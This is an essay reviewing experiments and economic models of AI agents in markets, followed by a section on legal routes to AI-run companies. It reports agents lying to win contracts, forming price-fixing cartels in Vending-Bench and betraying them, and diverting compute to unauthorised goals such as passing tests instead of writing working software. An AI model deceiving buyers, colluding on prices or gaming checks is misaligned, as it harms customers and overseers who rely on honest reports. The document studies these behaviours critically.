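A false claim matters more when it decides who gets a contract. For *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues wrote 50 cases in which a client describes a job and two agents bid for it. Each bidder has a private profile listing its true costs, skills and delivery times. In one case, the first bidder is cheap enough but too slow, and the second is fast enough but too expensive, so neither can bid honestly without admitting a shortcoming. GPT-4o plays the client and picks a winner based on what the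 bidders say. It also acts as an auditor, checking their statements against the profiles.

The bidders were told only to stress their strengths, but all six models that Ying and colleagues tested lied from the start, making at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. After each agent reviewed a session and rewrote its own strategy, the range rose to 90% to 98%, and the agents lied more often within a session. GPT-5, for example, made false claims in 78% of its turns, up from 64%, and its win rate rose from 6% to 48%.

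That gain is hard to interpret because, before the agents adapted, the two bidders' win rates under these instructions totaled at most 12%, although the client was supposed to choose one of them every time. The experiment also doesn't establish Ying and colleagues' claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy. Their agents revised their strategies only once and never formed a population, so the experiment couldn't test whether honest bidders could spread among lying ones.

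In a smaller test with ten cases, the researchers advised some agents to win without lying, and Gemini then won every contract. But the advised agents still made false claims in about 40% of their turns, so this result doesn't show that honest sellers can win. With the advice, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without it. The agents also still had permission to misrepresent themselves, which conflicted with the advice.

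Simple confusion does not explain the false claims. When asked to assess their own statements, agents that had not been encouraged to deceive recognised all their lies, while those encouraged to deceive overlooked up to a third of theirs.

The client could not check the bidders' claims and judged their trustworthiness by whether they sounded professional, consistent and reliable. In longer sessions the bidders could challenge each other, but neither could see the other's profile. Human judges who read the same transcripts chose the same winner 96% of the time, so a human client with no more information would have done little better.

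A real client learns more after signing, when the work arrives late or costs too much. Suppose an honest bidder wins 30% of contracts, a lying one wins 50%, and each contract brings a profit of 10. Lying then earns 5 per bid on average, against 3 for honesty. If clients catch half of the lying winners and make them pay compensation, honesty is more profitable once the compensation exceeds 8. If clients catch only one in ten, the compensation has to exceed 40.

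Some newer simulations give buyers more information. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), clients weigh a freelancer's price against a rating that reflects its recent paid work and training. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates both sides of a market, with agents that search, ask questions and negotiate before they buy. It was designed to measure what consumers gain and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation. Either kind of market could test whether better-informed buyers make honesty profitable. Asking questions would probably not have been enough to protect Ying's clients, since a bidder can lie again in its answer, but a rating based on finished work is harder to inflate with false claims.

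### Quality when nobody pays for it

Quality can fall even if no seller says anything false. Charlie Pilgrim and three colleagues showed this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their 20 agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. They answered arithmetic problems such as 60,494 × 65,125 − 15,306 × 43,936. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

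In one market, an agent paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid nothing for wrong answers but 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. Agents that ran out of money left the market. The researchers replaced each one with a new agent, whose instructions were those of one of the five most profitable agents, reworded by a language model. They ran each market ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

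Accuracy rose from 37% in the first round to 94% in the last when errors were fined. When only tokens cost money, it fell from 37% to 10%, and the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160.

Survival depended on the payment rules. In the market with fines, an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. One with 37% accuracy lost an average of 215 a round and went bankrupt around the fifth round. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens a round lost 209 a round and lasted about as long. An agent that wrote fewer than 100 tokens a round made a profit even if all its answers were wrong.

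Nobody intended the fall in accuracy. Neither the agents nor the model that reworded their instructions knew the payment rules, and the agents received no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds. But Sonnet 4.6 is much better at long sums when it writes out its working, so instructions that saved tokens also produced wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents, tokens used and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. Instructions that survived to the final rounds included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from the same founder. As with Alchian's travellers, someone who saw only the result might think the survivors had planned it.

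Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version without payments, in which they replaced two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant. The rewording may by itself favour longer and more careful answers. If so, charging for tokens reversed that tendency. The difference in final accuracy between the neutral version (67%) and the version with payments (10%) was significant.

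The experiment had no customers who could refuse a bad product. Every answer earned 100, so a wrong one never lost an agent a sale. The results therefore cannot show how often real buyers would let quality fall this far. The researchers also used a single model and a single kind of task, chosen because they already knew that written working improves accuracy. Neither market charged for both errors and tokens, as many real markets would.

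In the last round, agents in the market with fines wrote an average of 283 more tokens per answer than agents in the other market and got 84 more answers right in every hundred. By a rough estimate from these averages, careful work would cost less than careless work once the fine for an error exceeded about 337 units. Even with a fine that high, a careful agent would need about 460 units per answer to cover its tokens and occasional fines, over four times what the market paid. Buyers who want correct answers therefore have to pay enough for the work as well as check it.

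Much of the evidence on honesty fits the same explanation. El and Zou's audiences rewarded appeal and Ying's clients rewarded promises, so both got more of what they rewarded, with no safeguard for accuracy. A quality that nobody measures can also improve. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained fewer invented figures, even though the audience could not check the figures. Whether such a quality improves or worsens depends on what happens to accompany success in a particular model, which is hard to know in advance.

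### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Buyers can judge prices more easily than honesty or quality, but all the prices on offer may be too high. Older pricing programs learned to keep prices up in simulations, though *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that competitors could exploit these programs and that they often needed long training; language models come already trained.

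In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let two such models set prices against each other. After each round, each model saw both prices and its own sales. Their instructions were to pursue long-term profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation. They could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that the competitor was also a computer.

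Economists judge the results of such an experiment against two benchmarks. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller can earn more by changing its own price while the other's stays the same. The monopoly price is what one owner of both products would charge. An invented example gives an idea of the gap. Suppose 100 customers can each buy one of two similar products, which cost 1 to make, or buy nothing. The share who choose the first seller is

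*s*₁ = *x*₁ / (1 + *x*₁ + *x*₂)

where each *x* equals e^(8 − 4*p*) and *p* is that seller's price. Rounded to whole numbers, the formula gives these results.

| Prices | Each seller's sales | Each seller's profit | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive) | 47 | 22 | 6 |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly) | 37 | 34 | 27 |
| One cuts to 1.66, the other stays at 1.92 | 62 and 22 | 41 and 20 | 16 |

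The competitive price is above the cost of 1 because there are only two sellers and their products differ slightly. At the monopoly price, the sellers earn about 50% more than at the competitive price, and more than four times as many customers buy from neither. A seller who undercuts the monopoly price gains 7 for one round. If the rival responds and both then charge the competitive price for a round, the undercutter earns 12 less in that round than it did before the cut, which outweighs the gain.

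Fish and colleagues found that their agents quickly and consistently reached prices and profits above the competitive level. The size of the increase depended on small differences in the agents' instructions. Agents whose instructions repeated that they should focus on long-term profit earned close to monopoly profits. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that a lower price could sell more, though still above the competitive level. An owner could therefore raise prices for her customers by including a harmless-looking phrase in the instructions, even if she didn't want to collude.

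The agents' written reasoning suggested a cause, since those given the first text wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage advising against starting a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price than it had without the passage. The agents also tended to respond to a low price by charging low prices themselves for several rounds, which makes undercutting costly. Prices stayed above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues added random noise, paired different pricing agents or used the newer GPT-5.2.

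Patience makes this kind of restraint easier. In the example, if one price cut started an endless price war, a seller would avoid cutting as long as she valued a profit in the next round at about 40% or more of the same profit now. The agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) valued next-round profit at 95% of current profit. In all ten runs of the basic experiment, two equally patient agents settled into what the paper calls a collusive phase after about 195 rounds, at an average price of $1.80. In one run, the first agent opened at $5.00.

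Sellers can also avoid competing with each other. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to supply and divided the market between them. A customer in such a market would find two sellers but little competition to supply any one good.

### Instructions that improve themselves

Companies increasingly let AI revise the instructions it works under. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) tested how this affects prices. Two GPT-5.2 sellers competed for 30 rounds in each of four simulated markets. A language model then read the records and rewrote the strategic guidance both sellers shared. It did this three times, under a rule against naming specific prices, so that the guidance could not contain a secret agreement.

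Even without guidance, the sellers charged more than the competitive price. The guidance advised each seller to keep a steady gap from the rival's price, follow it when it rose, avoid matching it exactly and stop testing higher prices after a few weak results. This made prices steadier and brought each seller's profit closer to the monopoly level, with a similar effect in four markets new to the sellers. Total profit did not change significantly, so the guidance mainly made collusion more stable and divided its profits more evenly.

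Collusion was easier in this experiment than it would be between strangers, because one model saw both sellers' records and wrote guidance to raise their combined profit. Tian did not test a separate model advising each seller. AI-run companies could end up sharing an adviser if they bought their agents from the same developer and the developer improved them using data from all its customers.

Some evidence from real companies fits the experiments. Fish and colleagues cite research in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, though these firms may also differ in other ways.

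### The vending machine cartel

Fish's and Tian's sellers could communicate only through their prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, rival agents share a location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 used this freedom to form a price-fixing cartel.

Models differ in how readily they do this. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a contest between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in which only Fable 5 started price collusion. It also planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier, to make the competitor dependent on it and dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations at Andon, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

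For the round of 24 July 2026, Andon entered GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026) on his blog describes how they priced drinks. Each agent paid $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that all three would sell out within days at a profit. The others agreed, and Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14.

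The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64 and gave it the lowest price at the location. Customers saved only one cent a bottle. They would gain much more if the other sellers responded with cuts. At $1.70, for example, customers would save 45 cents compared with the agreed minimum, and the sellers would still earn 20 cents a bottle.

According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times gave Opus 5's result in this contest as $11,182, but TechFeed says that figure was the model's average over five runs as a single seller, so it can be compared with Opus 4.6's earlier score after all. TechFeed also notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models, so a model can do well on general tests of honesty and still join a cartel.

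Sol's lead of about $400 in a single round is too small to show that betraying the others was the best strategy. Sellers who remember a broken promise may refuse the next deal, which would hurt Sol but could help its customers.

The markets in these pricing contests had only two or three sellers, far fewer than a competitive market would have. More sellers make collusion harder to sustain. If the example with 100 customers had ten sellers instead of two, a seller who undercut the joint monopoly price would raise her profit from 10 to 31 for one round, and each round of the price war that followed would cost her about 7. Her rivals would have to keep prices down for more than three rounds to make undercutting unprofitable, whereas one round was enough with two sellers.

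AI agents might manage this, because they can notice a price cut within seconds and record who made it. They would find it harder to deter a newcomer, who has no share of the cartel's profits to lose by undercutting it. The July contestants never faced a newcomer, because the same three sellers stayed in the market all year.

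## Models of 2025 and 2026: when competition protects people and when it does not

The sellers in the experiments mostly supplied what buyers could see and pay for. But each experiment had its own products, prompts and language models, and a different choice might have changed the outcome. Four mathematical models published between September 2025 and November 2026 leave out most of these details and rest on a few assumptions about who competes and for what. Their results differ on whether competition protects people.

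### Two biased advisers

The contractors in Ying's experiment lied to a client who could not check their claims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a better-informed client who consults several AI advisers, none of which fully shares her aims. In its example, a doctor consults advisers supplied by drug companies. Each adviser prefers treatments that work but also prefers its own company's drug.

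An example with invented numbers shows how rivalry between advisers can help the doctor. Suppose drug A is right for half the patients and drug B for the other half. The right drug is worth 10 to a patient and the wrong one 4. Adviser A's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 5 if the doctor prescribes A or minus 5 if she prescribes B. Adviser B's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 5 for B or minus 5 for A. If the doctor consults only adviser A, it does best by recommending drug A for every patient, and she knows nothing that would make her refuse. Patients then get 7 on average and the adviser gets 12, whereas honest advice would give the adviser 10.

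This can't last once adviser B joins in. With everyone on drug A, adviser B gets only 2, but it would get 10 by telling the doctor which patients need which drug. The same is true of any other bad outcome. Because the two advisers' biases cancel, the average of their payoffs always equals the patients' average benefit. If that is less than 10, at least one adviser is also getting less than 10 and can do better by telling the truth. In the only equilibrium, meaning an outcome where neither adviser would gain by changing its advice alone, every patient gets the right drug.

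Collina and colleagues prove a general version. Let *U*₁ to *U*ₖ be the payoffs of *k* advisers. The user's own payoff has to be close to some weighted average of theirs,

*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c*,

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1, and *c* is any constant. If the gap is never more than ε, the user gets at least as much in every equilibrium as a perfectly aligned adviser would give her, minus 2ε. The theorem assumes that such an adviser could lead her to the best decision. No single adviser has to be anywhere near aligned, and each new one with a different bias makes the condition easier to meet.

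Biases that point the same way do not cancel. Suppose some patients need no drug, so going without is worth 10 to them and taking either drug is worth 8. Each company now gains 8 when the doctor prescribes its drug and loses only 2 when she prescribes the other. The advisers gain an average of 3 from any prescription, so their average payoff is 11 (8 + 3) when these patients take a drug and 10 when they don't. In the formula, ε is 1.5, so patients could end up as much as 3 below the best outcome. Adding an adviser from a health insurer that loses 3 on every prescription would restore the full guarantee, because its bias offsets the other two.

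The payoffs also determine whether collusion is a danger. In the first version, the advisers cannot gain by colluding, because their payoffs never total more than 20 and honesty already gives them that total. In the second, they gain by jointly keeping quiet about patients who need no drug. Sellers in the same industry often share such an interest, as the vending machine agents did when they agreed on a minimum price.

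Biases might also cancel because developers all aim at the user's interests but err in different directions. To test this, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its judgements as a person's. They then created 100 imperfect copies of the model by rewording its instructions. The best weighted mixture of the copies matched the original judgements much more closely than any single copy did, and a similar test with average human film ratings gave the same result. But rewording probably produces more varied errors than real development does, because developers train their models on much of the same data.

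In another version of the model, the user tests all the AIs and then works only with the one that serves her best on average, much as a business picks a supplier after a trial period. Again she does nearly as well as she would with an aligned AI, and this time the theorem requires no assumption about how easily an adviser could inform her.

All these results assume that the user knows the rule by which each AI answers, so she can tell honest advice from a lie worded the same way, which Ying's clients couldn't do. They also assume that the advisers all have the same information, but real companies know more about their own products than their rivals do. If only adviser A knew that drug A damages the liver, adviser B could not warn the doctor. The theorem's guarantee also covers only the user. It doesn't extend to people who live downstream from the drug factory, unless she counts their health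 as part of her own payoff.

### Farms that give beer away

The drug companies' advisers need the doctor, because only she can prescribe. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) removes this kind of dependence. In its model, AI agents run farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. Each round, a barley farm meets a hops farm, and they can make beer only if both agree to trade. Each farm then splits its beer between people, who consume it, and its own expansion. Some farms close every round, and the others take over their places in proportion to how much they have invested in expansion. Each new farm inherits its *constitution*, a short list of principles in ordinary language, from the farm that took over the place.

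People give the farms nothing in return, so a farm that sends them half its beer can expand only half as fast as one that sends none. Market selection therefore works against generosity from the first round. Chassang looked for principles that could survive this selection.

A plain altruist shares its beer and trades with anyone, so selfish farms trade just as often and outgrow it. An altruistic enforcer also refuses to trade with farms that do not share, which stops selfish farms. But a farm that shares and still trades with everyone escapes punishment and does at least as well as the enforcers. Farms like this can spread, and selfish farms then find partners again. Adding a rule against trading with farms that trade with selfish farms leads to the same problem, because nobody punishes farms that ignore the new rule. Chassang proves that every such list of rules breaks down, starting with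 the last rule.

A norm enforcer closes the gap by trading only with farms whose principles are as strict as its own, including this rule about whom to trade with. Suppose norm enforcers share half their beer and 10% of all farms are selfish. A selfish farm finds a willing partner one time in ten and can invest 0.1 units of beer on average. A norm enforcer finds one nine times in ten, keeps half the beer and invests 0.45, so the selfish farms die out. At 40% selfish farms, the figures are 0.4 and 0.3, and the norm enforcers die out instead. The outcome changes when one third of all farms are selfish.

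If farms occasionally change type at random, the population will eventually cross that point in both directions, but it will cross towards selfishness far more easily because the point lies below one half. In a population of ten farms, Chassang's formulas give a single selfish farm about a 1 in 38 chance of taking over from norm enforcers, and a single norm enforcer about a 1 in 20,000 chance of taking over from selfish farms. If these random changes are very rare and equally likely in both directions, norm enforcers make up the whole population only about 0.2% of the time in the long run, and even less with more farms. Chassang considers equal likelihood optimistic, since there are many ways to weaken a principle and few ways to rediscover it.

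Pragmatic norm enforcers try to avoid this fate by changing their behavior depending on how common they are. While they are too few, they trade with everyone and keep all their beer. They start sharing, and refusing to trade with other farms, only when their majority is large enough that this no longer puts them behind. To share half their beer, they have to wait until they make up two thirds of all farms. With two types of farm and very rare changes, they make up the whole population at least half the time. But this strategy gives people nothing whenever the enforcers are below the threshold.

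Chassang also ran the game with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, making the decisions. Each run had 100 farms and 100 rounds, with ten runs for each starting constitution. Farms revised their constitutions every round, and in a quarter of cases the model rewrote one principle from scratch. Forty farms changed hands each round. Chassang set this rate high to save time and money.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Total beer | Trades completed |
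|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain altruism | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcement | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcement | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Enforcement helped people but reduced the amount of beer made, because every refused trade left barley and hops unused. Norm enforcers sent people a larger share than ordinary enforcers did, but their total was 17% smaller, so people received about the same amount. Pragmatic farms sent people about a quarter more than either, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Pragmatic farms were also less strict than in the theory. They kept sharing 30% even with partners who promised nothing, and they relaxed their trading rules whenever the average share in the last round fell below 40%.

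None of the constitutions stopped the decline. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with one of the first three sent people only about 6% of their beer. They rarely became openly selfish. A constitution could hold no more than ten principles, and it was also the farm's only record of which seeds grew best. Over many revisions, promises to people became weaker or conditional, or were replaced by notes about seeds. Farms kept refusing trades after they had stopped sharing much, so people lost the benefit of the rule while the waste continued.

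These results count against part of Millidge's argument that competition can produce kindness. Human groups that punish cheats do well partly because the members they protect help one another, but the farms get no such benefit from feeding people. As Chassang points out, a group of sharing farms grows more slowly than a group of selfish ones, so competition between groups does not favour sharing either. Farms under this pressure could become honest with each other and still send people nothing.

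Enforcement also works only if farms depend on one another and can read one another's principles. A published constitution might not guide a company's actual decisions, and checking every decision could expose trade secrets. A farm that grew both barley and hops would not need partners, so a boycott could not hurt it. Chassang accepts that the approach fails if production becomes concentrated in this way. The falling cost of running large companies, which Hadfield and Koh discuss, makes such concentration a serious possibility.

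### What an agent gives up by diverting resources

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, models an economy in which people own all the companies, work in them and consume what they make. Each company hands its computing capacity to an AI agent, which uses some of it productively and diverts the rest to a task the owner did not authorise. A coding agent, for example, might spend capacity on passing tests instead of writing software that works. The owner knows that the agent may do this but cannot prevent it.

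The agent's choices maximise the sum of two things: the company's expected profit and a score from the unauthorised task. Each further unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before. The agent stops diverting when another unit would cost as much in expected profit as it adds to the score:

*m* × (marginal profit) = ψ / (*b*₀ + *b*).

Here *b* is the amount of diversion, and marginal profit is what the company would earn from one more unit of productive capacity. The number *m* is the share of profit the company can expect to keep, after allowing for a disaster that hits everyone, and ψ is the weight of the unauthorised score in the agent's choices. The number *b*₀ determines how quickly further diversion loses its appeal.

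If ψ and *b*₀ are both 1, the condition becomes *b* = 1/(*m* × marginal profit) − 1. This condition gives these results for a company with ample capacity.

| Share of profit kept (*m*) | Marginal profit | Diversion (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Doubling the marginal profit cuts diversion from 3 to 1, because the agent gives up more by neglecting its work. If the marginal profit from productive work were at least 1 and *m* were 1, the agent would divert nothing, even though its aims would still differ from the owner's.

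Market prices can bring about such a rise. When agents throughout the economy divert more, companies have less useful computing to combine with their workers, so they want fewer workers at the going wage. Since just as many people are looking for work, the wage falls until companies hire them all. With useful computing scarcer and labour cheaper, each remaining unit of useful computing earns more. Pinter calls this *price discipline*. In one of the paper's examples, halving useful computing would cut output by about 13% but raise the marginal value of that computing by about 74%. The wage would also fall by about 13%, so workers would bear part of the cost of this discipline.

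A shared risk has the opposite effect. Diversion can harm other companies, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In the model, more diversion across the economy makes a shared disaster more likely. The disaster destroys part of everyone's income but leaves the agents' scores unchanged. If agents expect a 40% chance of losing half of all profit, *m* is 0.8. Productive work is then worth less to them, so diversion in the table rises from 3 to 4, which makes the disaster even more likely.

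Together, the two forces can give an economy more than one possible outcome. In an example where total capacity is 1, Pinter finds equilibria with diversion of about 0.03, 0.35 and 0.87. At 0.03, the chance of disaster is about 14%, and most capacity goes into useful work. At 0.87, the chance of disaster is about 99%, and agents divert nearly everything because they expect hardly any profit to survive. The two cases differ only in what the agents expect. The middle equilibrium is unstable, since a small error in those expectations would grow until the economy reached one of the other two.

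Owners in this economy also tend to buy too much AI. When every owner adds capacity, wages rise, which weakens price discipline, and the common disaster becomes more likely. Each owner takes account of her own agent's diversion but ignores these wider effects. In Pinter's example, companies install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people. Prices do not reflect the harm from the excess capacity, and competition does not remove the excess, because an owner who held back alone would give up profit and hardly change the risk.

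With two industries, the market can also invest too little. In Pinter's example, people use software together with electronic devices, and software agents divert about 61% of their capacity while device agents divert only 0.25%. If device makers add capacity, software becomes relatively scarce, its price rises, and software agents return to useful work. One more unit of device capacity lowers total diversion by about 0.02 units, while one more unit of software capacity raises it by 0.63. A small charge on software capacity would therefore help people, and a small charge on device capacity would harm them. This exception disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

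Checking the agents more closely has a similar complication. A company that pays for hidden tests gets more useful work out of its agent. But if every company does this, production expands, wages rise and price discipline weakens, so adding checks without cutting other spending may not help people. In the model, moving a little money from new capacity to checks does help, because output stays about the same while diversion and risk fall.

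Pinter had no measurements of how much capacity real agents divert, so the paper roughly estimates the size of the problem using figures from four language models, versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. Each was asked three times about an imaginary population of 10,000 software companies. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The feedback from shared risk adds almost nothing. These figures are guesses from the kind of system whose conduct is in question, and low diversion was largely an input to the calculation. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, and in two of them the chance of disaster was about 68% and 83%.

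The wage is the part of the mechanism most in doubt for companies run entirely by AI. In another version of the model, Pinter lets AI do more of the work. A 10% fall in useful computing raises its marginal value by about 7% when tasks that need people account for 65% of production, and by about 6% when they account for 55%. If AI did everything in this version, scarcity would no longer raise the value of useful computing, unless some other limited input such as land or energy took the place of labour. Diversion still falls, from 11.4% of capacity when the share is 65% to 6.6% when it is 55%, because computing that can do more kinds of work is worth more to begin with. Automation therefore weakens the restraint that prices provide but gives agents a stronger reason to work.

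### Bargaining with an AI that needs less and less help

Pinter's companies always have some use for people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, worked out what happens as that use disappears. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other. Mohseni challenges the hope that people and AI will stay in such a relationship because each will go on needing the other.

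People and AI divide one unit of resources, and θ is the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without human help. If θ is 0.5, an AI that gives no weight to people's welfare will hand over at most half the resources, because it would do better alone than by giving up more. The share people need to stay as well off as before depends on how productive AI has made them. If AI makes resources five times as useful in their hands, they need a fifth of the total. Exchange can then protect them until the AI can produce 80% of its output alone.

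It may fail earlier, because an AI that needs people can still pay them poorly. An AI with strong bargaining power offers only enough to keep them working, or to match what they would have if the talks broke down. If the AI can outbid people for land and energy, a breakdown could leave them poorer than they were before AI existed.

In Mohseni's model, competition among AIs gets people a better offer. If several AIs want human help and people can work with only one, each AI raises its bid until winning is no better than losing, which happens when people get a share of 1 − θ. When θ is 0.5, people get half of everything, well over the fifth they need. When θ is 0.9, they get a tenth, which is too little no matter how many AIs are bidding. Competition affects who gets the value of human help, but it cannot keep that help valuable.

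Competition among people has the opposite effect. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several similar groups, those groups undercut one another until each is no better off than it would be without a deal. The gains then go to whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips. That group could stay well off until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else falls behind much sooner.

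Once the AI can manage without people, they depend on its care. Mohseni shows that when several AIs care about people, each would rather let the others give, because any gift benefits all the AIs that value human welfare. This makes human welfare a public good, and contributors usually provide too little of a public good when each decides separately. One generous AI is therefore not enough, and if the AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, it shrinks relative to the rest as it gives.

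The same growth rule lets uncaring variants spread. If caring variants leave 20% of their resources to people and an uncaring variant leaves nothing, the uncaring one grows 1.25 times as fast each round. It would go from 1% of the population to more than half in 21 rounds. Only an expected penalty of at least 20% stops it. A monitor that catches half the offenders and takes half of what they have would be enough, because the expected penalty is then 25%. But if the AIs supply the monitors, each uncaring AI also weakens enforcement. With these numbers, uncaring variants die out if they start below 20% of the population and take over if they start above it.

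Mohseni then models a scenario in which AI becomes more capable, more independent and harder to evaluate. The mutually beneficial arrangement ends earlier with selection among variants than with a fixed set of AIs, and faster selection ends it earlier still. The arrangement lasts longer if people's ability to evaluate AI does not deteriorate. The scenario is an illustration and includes no estimate of dates.

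Economic growth gives some reason for optimism. In a vastly larger economy, people might need only a thousandth of all resources, much as Christiano argued in 2021. Mohseni answers that an AI with no care and no need for people still gains by taking that thousandth, and that people need land, food and energy. Mohseni is right, but a smaller share is easier to defend. Under the same growth rule, an uncaring variant with an advantage of 0.1% would need about 4,600 rounds to grow from 1% of the population to half, and an expected penalty of 0.1% would stop it.

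AI may not be a party to the bargain, because an AI-run company that belongs to people and obeys them does not bargain on its own behalf. Mohseni accepts this and says that people then have to bargain with those who control the AI, so the care that matters is the owners' care for everyone else.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | What competes | What stays fixed | Are people still needed? | What competition does |
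|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collina and colleagues | AI advisers with different biases | The advisers' aims | Yes, the user makes the decision | Makes honest advice pay if the biases offset each other |
| Chassang | Farms that pass on their principles as they expand | The farms' need to trade with each other | No | Favours farms that keep their beer, though boycotts slow this down |
| Pinter | Companies that hire workers and buy computing capacity | The agents' aims and the number of workers | Yes, as workers and owners | Restrains diversion through prices but neglects shared risk |
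| Mohseni | AIs that bid for human help, and variants that grow by keeping resources | The total of resources | Less and less | Raises people's share while AI needs them, then removes care |

Much of the disagreement between the models depends on whether serving people is rewarded. The advisers want a decision that only the doctor can make. Pinter's agents lose profit when they neglect work people pay for. Chassang's farms get nothing for their beer, and an independent AI gets nothing for leaving resources to people.

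Suppose we change Chassang's game so that people pay for the beer with something the farms can use to expand. A farm that sends people half its beer gets back *r* times that beer's value, so its expansion is 0.5 + 0.5*r*, compared with 1 for a farm that keeps everything. Assume that farms trade with anyone and that expansion alone decides each type's share of the next round. If *r* is 0, farms that supply people fall from 99% of the population to less than half in seven rounds. If *r* is 0.9, this takes 90 rounds. If *r* is 1.1, they grow faster than the others and competition increases their share. The farms' principles are the same in all three cases, so the outcome depends on whether people can cover the cost of what they receive.

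Competition can therefore protect some people in an economy and not others. A shareholder with money to spend may be in roughly the situation Pinter's model describes, while someone with no wages, savings or shares already depends on gifts, as people do in Chassang's. A market can also move gradually from the first case to the second as human demand shrinks.

The models also differ in what can change over time. Collina and colleagues and Pinter hold the AIs' aims fixed, while Chassang and Mohseni let some types of AI replace others. This selection appears alongside the less hopeful results, but it could also strengthen the two more hopeful ones. If doctors kept the advisers whose patients recovered, developers would make more copies of the honest advisers. Diversion lowers a company's profit, so owners who could compare agents would replace those that divert most.

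Both improvements require that the people choosing can judge the results. Doctors who judged advisers by how convincing they sounded would select for persuasion, as the simulated shoppers did in El and Zou's experiment. Owners who couldn't see small amounts of diversion would let it spread, as the buyers do in Ely and Szentes's model.

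## Law for a company with no person in charge

Mohseni's model relies on penalties to stop AIs that leave people nothing, but someone has to identify the offenders and collect the penalties. A court can question an ordinary company's directors, read their letters and, in serious cases, send them to prison. If AI agents run the company, the court may find little more than an address and a bank account.

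### The people a company must have

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be human beings. Its courts have held since 1996 that directors who make no attempt to monitor the company can be personally liable. A board may therefore use AI agents for almost everything, but the directors take a legal risk if they never check what the agents do.

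The limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible. Its owners, called members, can lose what they put in but do not otherwise owe its debts. Their operating agreement sets out who runs the company and need not provide for a board. To found an LLC in Delaware, someone must file the address of its office and the name and address of an agent who will accept legal papers, but does not have to name an owner. *How to Count AIs* notes that in March 2025 the US Treasury also exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their real owners to it. Banks, however, must form a reasonable belief that they know who each customer is.

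A human owner can probably set up an AI-run company lawfully today by founding an LLC, opening its bank account and leaving every later decision to the agents. It is less clear whether the company could continue without her.

### An owner who resigns

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) argued that a company could legally exist with no person in charge. He started from Bitcoin, a digital currency that anyone can hold without a bank. A program could store files for customers, take payment in bitcoins and spend them on computing power. Another could run vending machines by paying people to fill them. But such programs could not own property, sign contracts or sue in their own names.

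An LLC can do all of these things. Bayern proposed that a person found one, write an operating agreement that puts the program in control, and then resign as its only member. But under a model statute that several states had adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The statute lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. The founder could therefore override that rule in the agreement, although Bayern acknowledged that its absence from the list might be an oversight.

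Only one state would need to permit companies with no person in charge, because American courts judge a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed. For the same reason, Bayern (2019) expected such companies to be able to operate in other jurisdictions. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017) discusses variants of the technique for creating them under English, German and Swiss law.

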